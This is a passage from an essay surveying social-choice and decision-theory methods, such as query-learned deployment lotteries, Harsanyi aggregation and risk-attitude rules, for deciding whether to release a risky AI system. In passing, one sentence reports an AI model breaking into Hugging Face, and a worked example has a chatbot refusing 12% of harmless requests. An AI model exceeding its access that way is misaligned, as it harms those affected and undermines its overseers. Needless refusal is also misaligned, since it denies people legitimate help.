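In their example, five supporters give 4 units each and one opponent gives 36. The opponent gives more than the supporters combined, 36 against 20, but the supporters' strength is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the opponent's is 36, so the agent may run. The formula gives more weight to broad support than to wealth, but still counts strong feelings. It requires reliable identity checks. If the opponent could pose as four people giving 9 each, the strength of the opposition would be (4 × 3)² = 144, enough to win.

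Chandra and colleagues restrict their system to agents whose effects people can reverse, and they let an independently certified safety limit override any amount of support. They don't offer it as a way to decide on catastrophic risks. Their reason for allowing intensity to count is still relevant to a release, but their method relies on correcting mistakes in the next round, so it is little use when there may not be a next round.

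### Looking for a mixture that everyone accepts

Voting on a single proposal can miss a compromise between several. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how a developer can find a mixture of deployment options that every stakeholder accepts when the stakeholders will answer only yes or no. One such mixture might send 90% of traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a safer one.

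In their model there are n stakeholders and m options. Stakeholder i gives option j a score uᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 and has a minimum standard τᵢ. A mixture gives each option a share xⱼ, and the shares add up to 1. Stakeholder i accepts the mixture if its average score meets her standard:

x₁uᵢ₁ + x₂uᵢ₂ + … + xₘuᵢₘ ≥ τᵢ

The developer does not know the scores or the standards. Choo and colleagues illustrate the model by applying the mixture (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) to an example with three stakeholders and three options.

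| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum standard | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but all three accept the mixture. For stakeholder 1, for example, the mixture scores 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64. If the stakeholders had voted on the three options one at a time, each with a veto, the vote would have ended in deadlock.

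The basic algorithm works as follows.

1. The developer picks a mixture that satisfies every standard it has learned so far. At the start it knows none. If several mixtures qualify, it takes the one with the most of option 1, then of option 2, and so on.
2. It asks the stakeholders whose standards it has not learned whether they accept the mixture. If they all do, the search is over.
3. When someone refuses, the developer learns exactly which mixtures she accepts. It first asks her about each option on its own. If she rejects them all, no mixture can satisfy her.
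4. Otherwise, it takes pairs made up of an option she rejects and one she accepts, and finds the share at which her answer changes from no to yes. It does this by repeatedly halving the range. m − 1 such turning points are usually enough to determine her whole boundary.
5. The developer adds her condition to its list and returns to the first step. If no mixture meets all the conditions on the list, it stops and reports that there is no solution.

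In the example, the developer starts by proposing option 1 alone, and stakeholder 2 refuses. After learning her boundary, the developer proposes 37.5% of option 1 and 62.5% of option 2. Stakeholder 3 refuses because her score is 0.2. Her turning point between options 1 and 3 is a 12.5% share of option 3. The next proposal is roughly 29.7% of option 1, 57.8% of option 2 and 12.5% of option 3, and everyone accepts it. This mixture differs from the one in the table because many mixtures satisfy all three stakeholders. The search takes 43 questions, and the developer never has to learn stakeholder 1's boundary.

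### How many questions it takes

The algorithm assumes that all scores and standards are multiples of a known step ε, which is 0.1 in the example. Without this assumption no finite number of questions would always be enough, since there might be only one acceptable mixture and its shares could be any real numbers. With it, the number of questions grows, in the worst case, no faster than

n² + nm log(1/ε),

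apart from a constant factor. The n² arises because the developer may have to put each new proposal to nearly everyone again.

A randomised version reduces the repetition. It learns the boundaries of a small random sample of stakeholders, proposes a mixture that suits them and checks it with everyone else. Those who object become more likely to enter the next sample. The expected number of questions is of the order of

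nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) · m log(1/ε).

For a million stakeholders and three options, and ignoring constants, this is about 40 million questions instead of a trillion.

Choo and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than asking everyone at least once, since anyone left unasked might refuse. When the number of stakeholders (n) exceeds the number of options (m), any method that is always correct needs at least on the order of (n − m) + (m − 1) log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. Even one stakeholder may require a number of questions proportional to the number of options. The method is therefore practical for four parties with spokespeople, but not for a public in which each person has a veto.

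### When no mixture exists

If the algorithm finds no solution, the developer's current options cannot meet all the standards. Choo and colleagues conclude that the developer should then change the options, for instance by adding safeguards or a safer mode, instead of continuing to look for a compromise. Proving that the standards conflict requires the standards of at most m stakeholders, however many there are in total.

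Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, give an example with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version gives a harmful reply to 1% and refuses 2%. A safety team will accept at most 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital at most 9% refusals, so any mixture that sends between 62.5% and 70% of conversations to the strict version suits both. Then a regulator limits harmful replies to 0.3%, which requires sending at least 87.5% of conversations to the strict version. The regulator's and the hospital's limits are enough to show that no mixture suits all three.

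The proof helps the developer see what to improve, though not who should give way. If engineers cut the strict version's refusals from 12% to 10% without making it more harmful, a mixture with 87.5% weight on the strict version would produce exactly 0.3% harmful replies and 9% refusals, and everyone would accept it.

If the developer cannot improve its options, it needs another rule. Teh and Goldberg look for the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. Finding it is computationally hard when there are many options, even if the developer knows everyone's standards, but manageable when there are few. The developer can also consult a sample of stakeholders instead of all of them. In Teh and Goldberg's simulations with 500 stakeholders, consulting 120 at random gave a mixture with, on average, fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible one. The sample must be random, because a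 developer that always consults the same internal teams and large customers can guarantee nothing about anyone else in the worst case.

Counting rejections, like any yes-or-no vote, doesn't show how far a mixture is from satisfying each stakeholder. In the chatbot example, only the regulator rejects 65% strict and only the hospital rejects 90% strict, so the count is a tie. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) therefore measures the distance between the mixture and the boundary of what each stakeholder accepts. The shortfall in a stakeholder's score would not be a reliable measure, because doubling all her scores and her standard would double the shortfall without changing any of her answers.

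That distance measures how far the shares would have to move, not how much the stakeholder would suffer. If large distances count for more than small ones, the best chatbot mixture is 78.75% strict, which is halfway between the hospital's limit and the regulator's cap and breaks both. Teh and Goldberg accept that safety requirements which must always hold should restrict the choice from the outset rather than be traded off in this way.

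### Partial deployment and a shared catastrophe

Mixing works for the chatbot because the requirements concern average rates. If a tenth of conversations go to a version that gives five times as many harmful replies, that version contributes a tenth of its usual harm. A shared catastrophe need not work like that, because one event is enough. Suppose the probability of catastrophe when a share x of traffic goes to a dangerous model is

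p(x) = a + bx,

where a is the risk from running the model at all and b is the part that grows with use. If a full release carries a 3% risk and all of it grows with use, sending the model 10% of traffic reduces the risk to 0.3%. If 2 percentage points come from running the model at all, the risk falls only to 2.1%.

That fixed part may be large. The harm a thief could do with a stolen model would not depend on how much traffic the model had received, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had received none from the public. Attackers can also send repeated requests. If each request has an independent 10% chance of reaching the dangerous model, someone who sends ten has a 65% chance of reaching it at least once, and someone who sends 44 has a 99% chance. Assigning each user permanently to one model would prevent this, unless attackers could open more accounts.

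Whether the parties accept a partial release can depend on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose that a 10% release brings a tenth of the benefit, raising everyone's living standard from 100 to 110. If the risk also falls to a tenth, the public accepts a partial release of any system whose full release would carry a risk of up to 1.75%, compared with 0.75% for a full release. The limit is higher because the first gains in income are worth the most to a cautious person. But if the risk does not fall at all, the limit drops to 0.175%. A partial release would then be harder to justify than a full one, because the public would bear the whole risk for a small part of the benefit.

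A developer could make the risk truly proportional by holding a single lottery with a 10% chance of releasing the dangerous model to everyone. This would not persuade the public either, because under expected utility theory, someone who prefers no release to release also prefers no release to any chance of release. A lottery between two options can satisfy everyone only if each option fails different people, or if people would accept less than they would have without the release.

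The agreement would also collapse if stakeholders could still use their vetoes after the draw. In the three-stakeholder example, every option falls short of somebody's standard, so any single draw would leave at least one person with an option she had rejected, and she would veto it.

Partial release lets the developer learn from a small first stage before deciding on the next, an advantage the model leaves out. This helps with failures that give some warning and can be contained, but not with a first failure that ends everything.

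### Cautious and untruthful stakeholders

Choo and colleagues assume that stakeholders judge mixtures by expected utility. Teh and Goldberg point out that a stakeholder's scores can already reflect her caution about the consequences of each option. But she must still judge a mixture by the plain average of those scores, so the assumption excludes people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

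Suppose a single draw decides which option everyone gets, and the three stakeholders use risk-weighted expected utility with squared probabilities. Stakeholder 3 has an 85% chance of a score of 0.2 and a 15% chance of 1.0, so she values the mixture at 0.2 + 0.15² × 0.8 = 0.218, below her standard of 0.3. The other two value it at 0.514 and 0.549, also below their standards. All three therefore reject a mixture they would have accepted under expected utility, and no other mixture would satisfy all three. The problem largely disappears if the scores are average rates over millions of requests, as it does when an AI agent makes many independent choices.

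The model also assumes that stakeholders don't lie. In the chatbot example, before the regulator steps in, the safety team wants as much of the strict version as possible and the hospital wants as little as possible. The safety team can get 70% strict by claiming it would refuse anything lower, and the hospital can get 62.5% by claiming it would refuse anything higher. If both do this, the algorithm finds no acceptable mixture, and the developer may spend months redesigning a system that already met both of their real standards.

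## Adding or averaging risk attitudes

Adding up the parties' utilities, unlike counting their votes, lets one strong objection outweigh several mild approvals. The main argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that any group accepting three fairly ordinary assumptions must decide by adding utilities. He left open how much weight each person's utility should get, and in the four-party example the choice of weights can move the limit from 20.4% to 2.5%.

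### Harsanyi's theorem

Mongin and Pivato set out the premises, which apply when everyone uses the same probabilities.

1. Each person's preferences between risky options satisfy expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences satisfy it too.
3. Society follows the unanimity principle. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if someone prefers the first while nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

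Society's utility W for an option must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant.

To follow the proof, we can describe each option by the list of everyone's expected utilities. When two options have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's utility can therefore depend only on the list. If a coin flip decides between two options, each person's expected utility for the flip is halfway between her utilities for the options, and by the second premise the same is true of society. For example, if society gives the list (1, 0) a utility of 3 and the list (0, 1) a utility of 1, it must give (0.5, 0.5) a utility of 2. Only a weighted sum plus a constant gives the right average for every such gamble, at all odds. The weights are positive because society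 must prefer a change that benefits one person and leaves the others indifferent.

Applied to a release, the theorem has a simple consequence. The group's acceptance threshold P is a weighted average of the parties' own thresholds,

P = w₁p₁∗ + w₂p₂∗ + w₃p₃∗ + w₄p₄∗,

where the shares w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. Each party's share is proportional to its weight aᵢ multiplied by the difference between its utility after success and its utility after catastrophe. The limit must therefore lie somewhere between the public's 0.75% and the investors' 52.6%. But it can lie anywhere between them, because any positive weights satisfy the three premises.

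Equal weights mean nothing until somebody fixes the scale of each person's utility function. Multiplying a person's utilities by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her count ten times as much in the sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that even a version of the theorem for infinitely many people cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of utility has a meaning of its own.

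Another argument by Harsanyi, from 1953, might supply the missing weights. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's preferences and circumstances, and so averages everyone's utilities. However, the observer still has to compare an investor's utilities with a citizen's before averaging them. Mongin and Pivato also report Prasanta Pattanaik's objection that anyone who chooses between such lotteries must have their own attitude to risk. Two impartial observers could therefore reach different answers.

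### Four scales and four limits

Relative utilitarianism is one well-known way of fixing the scale. As Karni and Weymark (2024) describe it, each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best before anyone adds them up. In the four-party example, catastrophe is then 0 for everybody and success is 1. The status quo is again worth 1 − p∗ to each party, which adds up to 3.182. A release with risk p has a total expected utility of 4(1 − p), so society accepts it if

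4(1 − p) ≥ 3.182,

which gives a limit of 20.4%. This is the plain average of the four thresholds.

One could instead set the status quo at 0 and success at 1 for everyone. Compared with the gain from success, a catastrophe then costs the investors 0.9, the developers 3.3, the users 18 and the public 132. These add up to 154.2, and society accepts the release if

4(1 − p) ≥ 154.2p,

which gives a limit of 2.5%. No party has changed its preferences, and each still has a weight of 1.

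Two other scales are just as easy to defend. The table shows all four, with the share of each party's threshold in the average.

| What counts equally for every party | Investors | Developers | Users | The public | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole range from catastrophe to success | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 20.4% |
| The gain from success | 1% | 3% | 12% | 84% | 2.5% |
| The loss from catastrophe | 39% | 24% | 19% | 18% | 26.9% |
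| One more unit of living standard today | 3% | 5% | 15% | 78% | 4.0% |

Choosing between these rows is a moral decision because it determines whose losses society should prevent. Suppose rescuers could save either one citizen or a group of investors from falling to a living standard of 10. The citizen's loss of 132 outweighs the combined losses of 146 investors if everyone's gain from success counts equally, but those of only two investors if the whole range counts equally. Anyone who thinks the rescuers should save as many people as possible would count everyone's loss from catastrophe equally, and must therefore accept a limit of 26.9%, the highest of the four.

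Counting people instead of parties lowers the limits but doesn't remove the difficulty. In the society of 10,000 people described earlier, most of whom are members of the public, equal ranges give a limit of 3.5% and equal gains give 1.1%.

Relative utilitarianism is attractive because it treats everyone's range alike. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes how the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from general principles by weakening the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. But the rule depends on which outcomes are listed, so whoever draws up the list can change the decision. Adding a worse disaster that this release cannot cause, with a living standard of 1, nearly doubles the limit, to 39.3%. The new disaster takes up most of the scale for the cautious parties, so the difference between 10 and 200 now counts for little.

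Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, instead look for a scale on which a transfer from a rich person to a poor one counts as an improvement and a population with more risk-averse people has lower welfare. In the example, counting one more unit of living standard today equally for everyone has both effects, at least for transfers from someone above the status quo to someone below it. This is a reasonable way to choose a scale, but it relies on a view about distribution that does not follow from the theorem.

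### Is the utility of a cautious person her welfare?

Harsanyi took his result as support for utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in the sum might not measure welfare, and John Weymark's 1991 survey of the debate persuaded many others. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, an introduction to the subject, notes that the philosopher John Broome calls Sen's objection the "standard objection".

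Mongin and Pivato explain it with someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Her utility function must then satisfy

U(500) − U(0) > U(1,000) − U(500).

The inequality only restates her preference between the two options, so it doesn't show that the first $500 does her more good than the second. Cubing all her expected utilities, or taking their exponentials, would give numbers that rank every option in the same order but might reverse the inequality. Expected utility theorists use U for convenience, because only U and its rescaled versions let them value a gamble by averaging over its outcomes.

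The public's loss of 132 in the example could likewise come from real harm or from a dislike of gambling. Utilitarians would want to count the harm in full, but it is less clear that they should count a dislike of gambling in the same way.

As Mongin and Pivato point out, this argument shows only that the utilities need not measure welfare, though critics sometimes claim it shows more. The utilities may still measure welfare. Harsanyi believed they did, and he attributed risk aversion about money to its diminishing value. If he was right, the remaining task is to compare one person's welfare with another's, but if Sen was right, society must also decide what to do about attitudes to risk once it has separated them from welfare.

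### Separating welfare from risk attitude

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, proposes a way to make that separation using only people's preferences. He treats utility as depending on two things: how much welfare each outcome brings, and how the person feels about risk in welfare itself, which he calls intrinsic risk. His main assumption is that this feeling does not depend on how well off the person already is. If someone finds an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 as good as a certain 1.4, she must also find an even chance of 2 or 3 as good as a certain 2.4. He also assumes that situations can be arbitrarily good or bad. Finally, he picks a reference situation, such as the poverty line, and sets everyone's welfare there at 0 and the welfare from a small improvement at 1.

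These assumptions are enough to determine a person's welfare function. For the family of utility curves in the four-party example, welfare is

W(x) = r · ln(x / r),

where r is the living standard in the reference situation. The coefficient θ has disappeared, so the four parties have the same welfare function. With r = 100, success adds 69.3 to each party's welfare and a catastrophe subtracts 230.3. All the disagreement now comes from their attitudes to intrinsic risk, which Dietrich measures as (1 − θ)/r. This is 0.01 for the investors, 0 for the developers, −0.01 for the users and −0.02 for the public. Investors who seemed neutral when the risk concerned living standards turn out to like risk in welfare.

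A society that is neutral about intrinsic risk would accept the release at any probability up to 69.3 / (69.3 + 230.3) = 23.1%. Even if all four parties were as cautious as the public, the limit would still be 23.1%, about 30 times as high as any of them wanted. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi's utilitarianism tacitly assumes this neutrality and so overrules people's own attitudes to risk. He proposes risk-impartial utilitarianism instead, under which society measures welfare separately and then adopts people's average attitude to risk.

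As a rough illustration, the plain average of the four attitudes in the example is −0.005, which corresponds to θ = 1.5. A society that applied this average attitude to average welfare would accept a risk of up to 11.9%. The investors' enthusiasm partly offsets the public's caution, but this limit is about half the neutral one.

Dietrich's approach answers Sen's objection more directly than any choice of scale does, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. It gives two people with identical preferences identical welfare functions, so it cannot distinguish the coffee drinker who cannot stand a second cup from the one who dislikes risking the first. Dietrich concedes that fixing everyone's welfare at a common reference point is "far from innocent", because it treats people as alike at that point. Death would also need its own welfare level, as in Jones's model, because logarithmic welfare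 has no lower limit.

Some think society should be more cautious than its members, rather than average their attitudes to risk. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) argues that people acting on behalf of others ought to take fewer risks than they would for themselves. It criticises one of Harsanyi's additional assumptions for requiring society's attitude to risk to match the individual's exactly. Harsanyi wrote in 1975 that acting for society calls for "higher standards of rationality", but he meant stricter adherence to expected utility theory, not greater caution. However, extra caution can override everyone's wishes. In the four-party example, a society with a risk limit of 0.5% would reject a release at 0.6% that all four parties wanted.

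### Averaging what the release is worth to each party

Another method averages the parties' certain equivalents, the guaranteed living standards they value as much as the release. It requires neither utility scales nor welfare measurement. At a 3% risk the average is 140, which is better than the status quo of 100, and it stays above 100 until the risk reaches 12.6%.

*Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) studies a planner who dislikes inequality and so applies a second utility function to each person's certain equivalent before averaging. If that function is a logarithm, the limit in the example falls to 6.8%. As the planner's aversion to inequality grows without bound, the decision comes to depend only on the most risk-averse person, and the limit approaches 0.75%. In the paper's investment problems, the logarithmic planner chooses as if everyone were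 the average person. This doesn't hold for a release with two very different outcomes, where the average person (θ = 1.5) has a threshold of 11.9%, compared with the planner's 6.8%.

The method always respects unanimous preferences, because whenever everyone's certain equivalent rises, so does the average. Harsanyi's theorem therefore implies that it violates expected utility theory at the level of society unless it is a weighted sum of utilities. It also mixes judgements about risk with judgements about inequality. The gap between the investors' 194.3 and the public's 55.5 reflects only a difference in how they value the gamble beforehand, since all four parties will have the same living standard whatever happens.

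### Defaulting to caution

All these rules require knowing the parties' attitudes to risk, but a developer might be releasing a system to billions of people it has never asked. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose risk-weighted theory lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes, argues that when deciding for someone else, one should use that person's attitude to risk if one knows it. Otherwise, one should use the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that the person could not reasonably complain that the choice was too risky. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) examines this rule at length.

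Buchak thinks it is not unreasonable, though close to the limit, to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. In her theory, this means giving a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of one sixth. If the weight is the probability raised to a power, that power is about 2.58. Someone with logarithmic welfare would then have an acceptance threshold of 9.7%, compared with 23.1% if she used plain probabilities. If her welfare flattened as fast as the public's utility does in the example, her threshold would fall from 0.75% to 0.29%. So even under a rule designed to be cautious, the threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for people's welfare.

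It is also unclear what counts as knowing somebody's attitude. A poll could show that 70% of people are bolder than the default without revealing which 70%. Read strictly, Buchak's rule would still apply the cautious default to each person the pollsters had not interviewed.

Her rule covers one individual's decisions, so a group needs a way to combine its members' attitudes to risk. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, suggests averaging people's weighting functions, with more weight on those of more cautious people. Society then applies the combined function to total welfare. For example, if two groups have logarithmic welfare, and one uses plain probabilities while the other squares them, their thresholds are 23.1% and 12.3% respectively. If the cautious group's function gets three times the weight of the other's, the combined threshold is 14.1%.

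Mogensen objects to the order of these steps. In his example, the prizes for Afryea and Beom-seok depend on which of 100 tickets comes up.

| Tickets | Gamble E: Afryea | Gamble E: Beom-seok | Gamble F: Afryea | Gamble F: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| 90–99 | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 100 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

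Let $1 million bring each of them a welfare of 1 and $5 million a welfare of 2, and let both square their probabilities. Afryea values E at 0.990 and F at 1, and Beom-seok values E at 0.012 and F at 0.020, so both prefer F. Yet total welfare is the same under E and F whichever ticket comes up. Pettigrew's method, which looks only at totals, is indifferent between them. For Mogensen, a planner who chose E could hardly claim to respect the attitudes of two people who both wanted F. Respect requires evaluating the gamble from each person's point of view first and adding afterwards. (A slight improvement to E would then create a worse conflict, in which everyone prefers the option that is sure to do less good.)

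Pettigrew replies that society has to justify to people only the weighting function it uses, not every choice it makes with that function. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because E is no better than F by that function either. He concludes that deference to people's risk attitudes must rest on an ideal of respect for persons, not on a concern for good outcomes alone.

Both orders of calculation give the same result if everyone would be equally well off after a success and equally badly off after a catastrophe, even when people weight probabilities differently. The order matters when some people do well in the outcomes where others do badly, for instance if investors profit from a system that puts users out of work.

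Mogensen's other objection applies directly to extinction. A person who would never be born if humanity died out has no level of welfare in that outcome, so one cannot calculate what the release is worth to her. One could set her welfare at zero in that case, but Mogensen finds it incredible that a person who never exists has any level of welfare. One could instead consider only people who are certain to exist, which he thinks reasonable. The ideal of respecting risk attitudes would then have little to do with the long-run future, and the loss of later generations would have to count in some other way.

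Caution about the future can even lead a planner to prefer extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, while survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −50. On average, survival is worth 40. With Buchak's rough limit and the same power function, it is worth −50 + 0.267 × 150, or about −10, so the planner would prefer extinction. Pettigrew derives a similar result and takes it as a reason to distrust such arguments, not as advice. The result still shows that a default to risk avoidance counts against a dangerous release only if survival without the release looks safe enough.

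### Cautious people and a bolder society

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, proves that the unanimity principle conflicts with the modest requirement that a society become more careful if its members do. When both people and society satisfy expected utility theory, the two requirements hold together only if society copies one person's preferences. Who that person is can depend on how people rank riskless outcomes, but not on their attitudes to risk. If people care only about their own living standard and everyone prefers more, only one set of rankings is possible, so the same person is always the dictator.

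We can compare how cautious two societies are only if they rank riskless outcomes the same way. Otherwise, one might refuse a gamble because it dislikes the outcomes rather than the risk. So for a society to become more cautious as its members do, its ranking of riskless outcomes must stay the same when their risk attitudes change. But by Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, so the curvature of those utilities, which reflects members' risk attitudes, affects how society ranks unequal distributions.

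Hayashi gives the example of two people who are at first risk neutral and later become risk averse. To illustrate with numbers, suppose society must choose between giving one person 100 and the other nothing for certain, and a coin flip that gives both people 35 or both people 45. When both are risk neutral, society adds up their living standards and prefers the certain 100 to a total of 70 or 90. If each person's utility becomes the square root of her living standard, the certain option scores 10 and the coin flip scores either 11.8 or 13.4. Society now chooses the coin flip, even though both people have become more cautious, because adding up their curved utilities makes it averse to inequality.

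A shared catastrophe involves no inequality of that kind, and with any of the four scales in the table above, society's limit falls when a party becomes more cautious. But a different choice of scale can bring the problem back. Under relative utilitarianism with the extra disaster on the list, the limit was 39.3%. If the users became as cautious as the public, it would rise to 41.1%, because the difference between success and this catastrophe would be an even smaller part of their scale.

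Hayashi sees two ways to avoid a dictator. Society can let people's risk attitudes influence its choices between certain outcomes, which means accepting cases like the coin flip. Or it can stop treating risk attitudes as a matter of taste for which each person is responsible, and give up the unanimity principle. He notes that economists already doubted this principle when people hold different beliefs, and his result gives a reason to doubt it even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

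### Leaving some options unranked

Every rule so far assumes that each party has one definite threshold, though few people could say whether they would accept a 2% chance of catastrophe but not a 3% chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) allows for this indecision by giving each person a set of utility functions. A person considers one option at least as good as another only if all their functions rank it at least as high, and reserves judgment if the functions rank the two options in conflicting ways.

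Suppose we consider only the users and the public. The users are unsure where their θ lies in the range from 1 to 2, and the public is unsure where its θ lies in the range from 2 to 3. The users accept any risk below 5.3%, refuse any above 23.1% and are undecided in between. The public is undecided between 0.75% and 5.3%. At a risk of 10%, the public prefers no release and the users are undecided.

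The usual unanimity principle does not apply here, because the users do not share the public's preference. But neither group thinks releasing the system is at least as good as withholding it. Kurata and Nakamura propose that society should respect this kind of agreement too, so if nobody considers one option at least as good as another, society must not either. Under this rule, society may oppose the release or reserve judgment, but it cannot endorse the release.

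They show what the new principle implies when nobody doubts the order of at least one pair of outcomes, such as success and catastrophe. For every combination of utility functions, one from each person's set, society's set must contain a weighted sum of the functions in that combination. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed in 2015 that the ordinary unanimity principle has the converse requirement. Each of society's functions must be a weighted sum of some combination, but society can ignore the other combinations.

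Suppose every party is unsure whether its threshold is 0.75% or 5.3%. Under the ordinary principle alone, a developer acting for society could discard the lower figure and claim that everyone accepts 5%. Adding the second principle prevents this, because the two together require society to be exactly as unsure as its members.

The result still does not determine the weights. If the users and the public count equally and their utilities run from 0 at catastrophe to 1 at success, society accepts a risk below 3.0%, rejects one above 14.2% and has no ranking in between. Somebody then has to decide who bears the burden of proof. The limit is 3.0% if the developer must show that release is at least as good as no release, and 14.2% if opponents must show that it is worse. An incomplete ranking reflects more accurately what people know of their own preferences, but because it leaves some risks unranked,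 it makes the burden of proof more important.

### What a developer would have to find out

The rules need very different information, as the table shows. The limits for the four-party example are not all comparable, because some of them depend on an extra assumption about welfare.

| Rule | Limit in the example | What somebody must know or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Add utilities, equal ranges | 20.4% | Each party's threshold, and the best and worst outcomes that count |
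| Add utilities, equal gains | 2.5% | Each party's threshold, and why success should count as an equal gain for all |
| Average the certain equivalents | 12.6% | What each party would accept for certain in place of the release |
| Dietrich's rule, rough version | 11.9% | Each party's preferences over many gambles, a reference situation and the welfare level of death |
| Buchak's default | 9.7% with logarithmic welfare | People's welfare in each outcome, whose attitudes are known and how much caution is reasonable |
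| Kurata and Nakamura's principle | No single figure | Each party's range of utility functions, the weights and the burden of proof |

Adding utilities requires the least information, because a developer could get the thresholds from a poll. But no poll can determine which scale to use. The other rules require facts about welfare or detailed preferences that nobody has measured for outcomes this large.

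Adding also gives the parties a reason to exaggerate, and the choice of scale determines who benefits. If the public claimed a threshold of 0.01% instead of 0.75%, the limit with equal gains would fall from 2.5% to 0.04%, while the limit with equal ranges would barely move. If the investors claimed they would accept any risk at all, the limit with equal ranges would rise from 20.4% to 32.3%, while the limit with equal gains would hardly change. A developer that relied on stated thresholds would therefore need a way to check them, or would have to use the median, which ignores how much each party has at stake.

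## When everyone prefers an option that is sure to turn out worse

At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, all four parties in the example prefer release, so the unanimity principle favors release without the need for a scale, a weight or a vote. But this principle can conflict with an equally basic rule about uncertainty, even when everyone is rational and agrees on the probabilities.

### Two principles and a coin toss

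*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) uses a version of the unanimity principle on which one option is better for society than another if everyone whose prospects differ between the two prefers the first. Cibinel applies the principle only where it is hardest to resist, when everyone has the same evidence, uses the same probabilities, knows what would be good for them, and has rational preferences. Only their preferences about their own welfare count. A planner who overrides people under these conditions cannot claim to be correcting a mistake.

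The other principle, statewise dominance, compares the outcomes of options in each state, meaning each way the uncertainty could resolve. If one option's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, that option is at least as good. For example, someone who would do better to take the train whether or not it rains should take the train. Cibinel uses a slightly different pair of conditions. An option is better than another if its outcome is better in every state, and it cannot be better unless its outcome is better in at least one.

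Now suppose a planner must choose between two options for Ann and Ben, whose welfare depends on a coin toss.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ann 4, Ben 10 | Ann 4, Ben 0 |
| Y | Ann 10, Ben 6 | Ann 0, Ben 6 |

Ann is cautious and prefers a guaranteed 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, although the gamble averages 5. Ben likes risk and prefers the same gamble to a guaranteed 6. Both therefore prefer X, which gives Ann the 4 and Ben the gamble. Either theory of risk allows these preferences. If Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare and Ben's is the square of his, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed 2.5 for her and a guaranteed 7.1 for him. Risk-weighted theory gives the same values if Ann squares the probability of winning and Ben takes its square root.

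By the unanimity principle, X is better. But on heads, Y gives welfare levels of 10 and 6, compared with 10 and 4 under X. On tails, Y gives 6 and 0, compared with 4 and 0. Y has the better set of welfare levels however the coin lands, so by statewise dominance Y is better.

This comparison relies on an impartiality assumption called anonymity, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who gets which level of welfare. The assumption is needed because Y is worse for Ben on heads and worse for Ann on tails. On heads, X gives Ann 4 and Ben 10, which by anonymity is just as good as Ann at 10 and Ben at 4. Y is better than that because it gives Ann 10 and Ben 6. The same reasoning applies to tails.

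The philosopher Simon Blessenohl presented this problem as a dilemma in 2020. According to Cibinel's summary in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), anyone who chooses for people with different risk attitudes must sometimes pick either "acts that everyone disprefers or else acts that are sure to turn out worse". Blessenohl shows that if rational people may differ in their attitudes to risk, unanimity and statewise dominance are inconsistent given the impartiality assumption, which he calls Constant Anonymity.

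Such cases are easy to construct from any gamble that Ben values more than Ann does and two certain amounts between their valuations. Under X, Ann gets the smaller amount and Ben gets the gamble. Under Y, Ann gets the gamble and Ben gets the larger amount. Both prefer X, but Y gives the better set of levels in every state. Ben need not like risk. If he were risk neutral, he would value the gamble at 5, and the example would still work if Y gave him 4.5 instead of 6.

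### How much the conflict depends on the example

A similar conflict arises for a planner who cares about both total welfare and equality. *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* (Nissan-Rozen, 2020) gives an example with two patients and two equally likely states.

| Distribution | State 1: patient 1 | State 1: patient 2 | State 2: patient 1 | State 2: patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
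| A | 0 | 2.7 | 7 | 2.7 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

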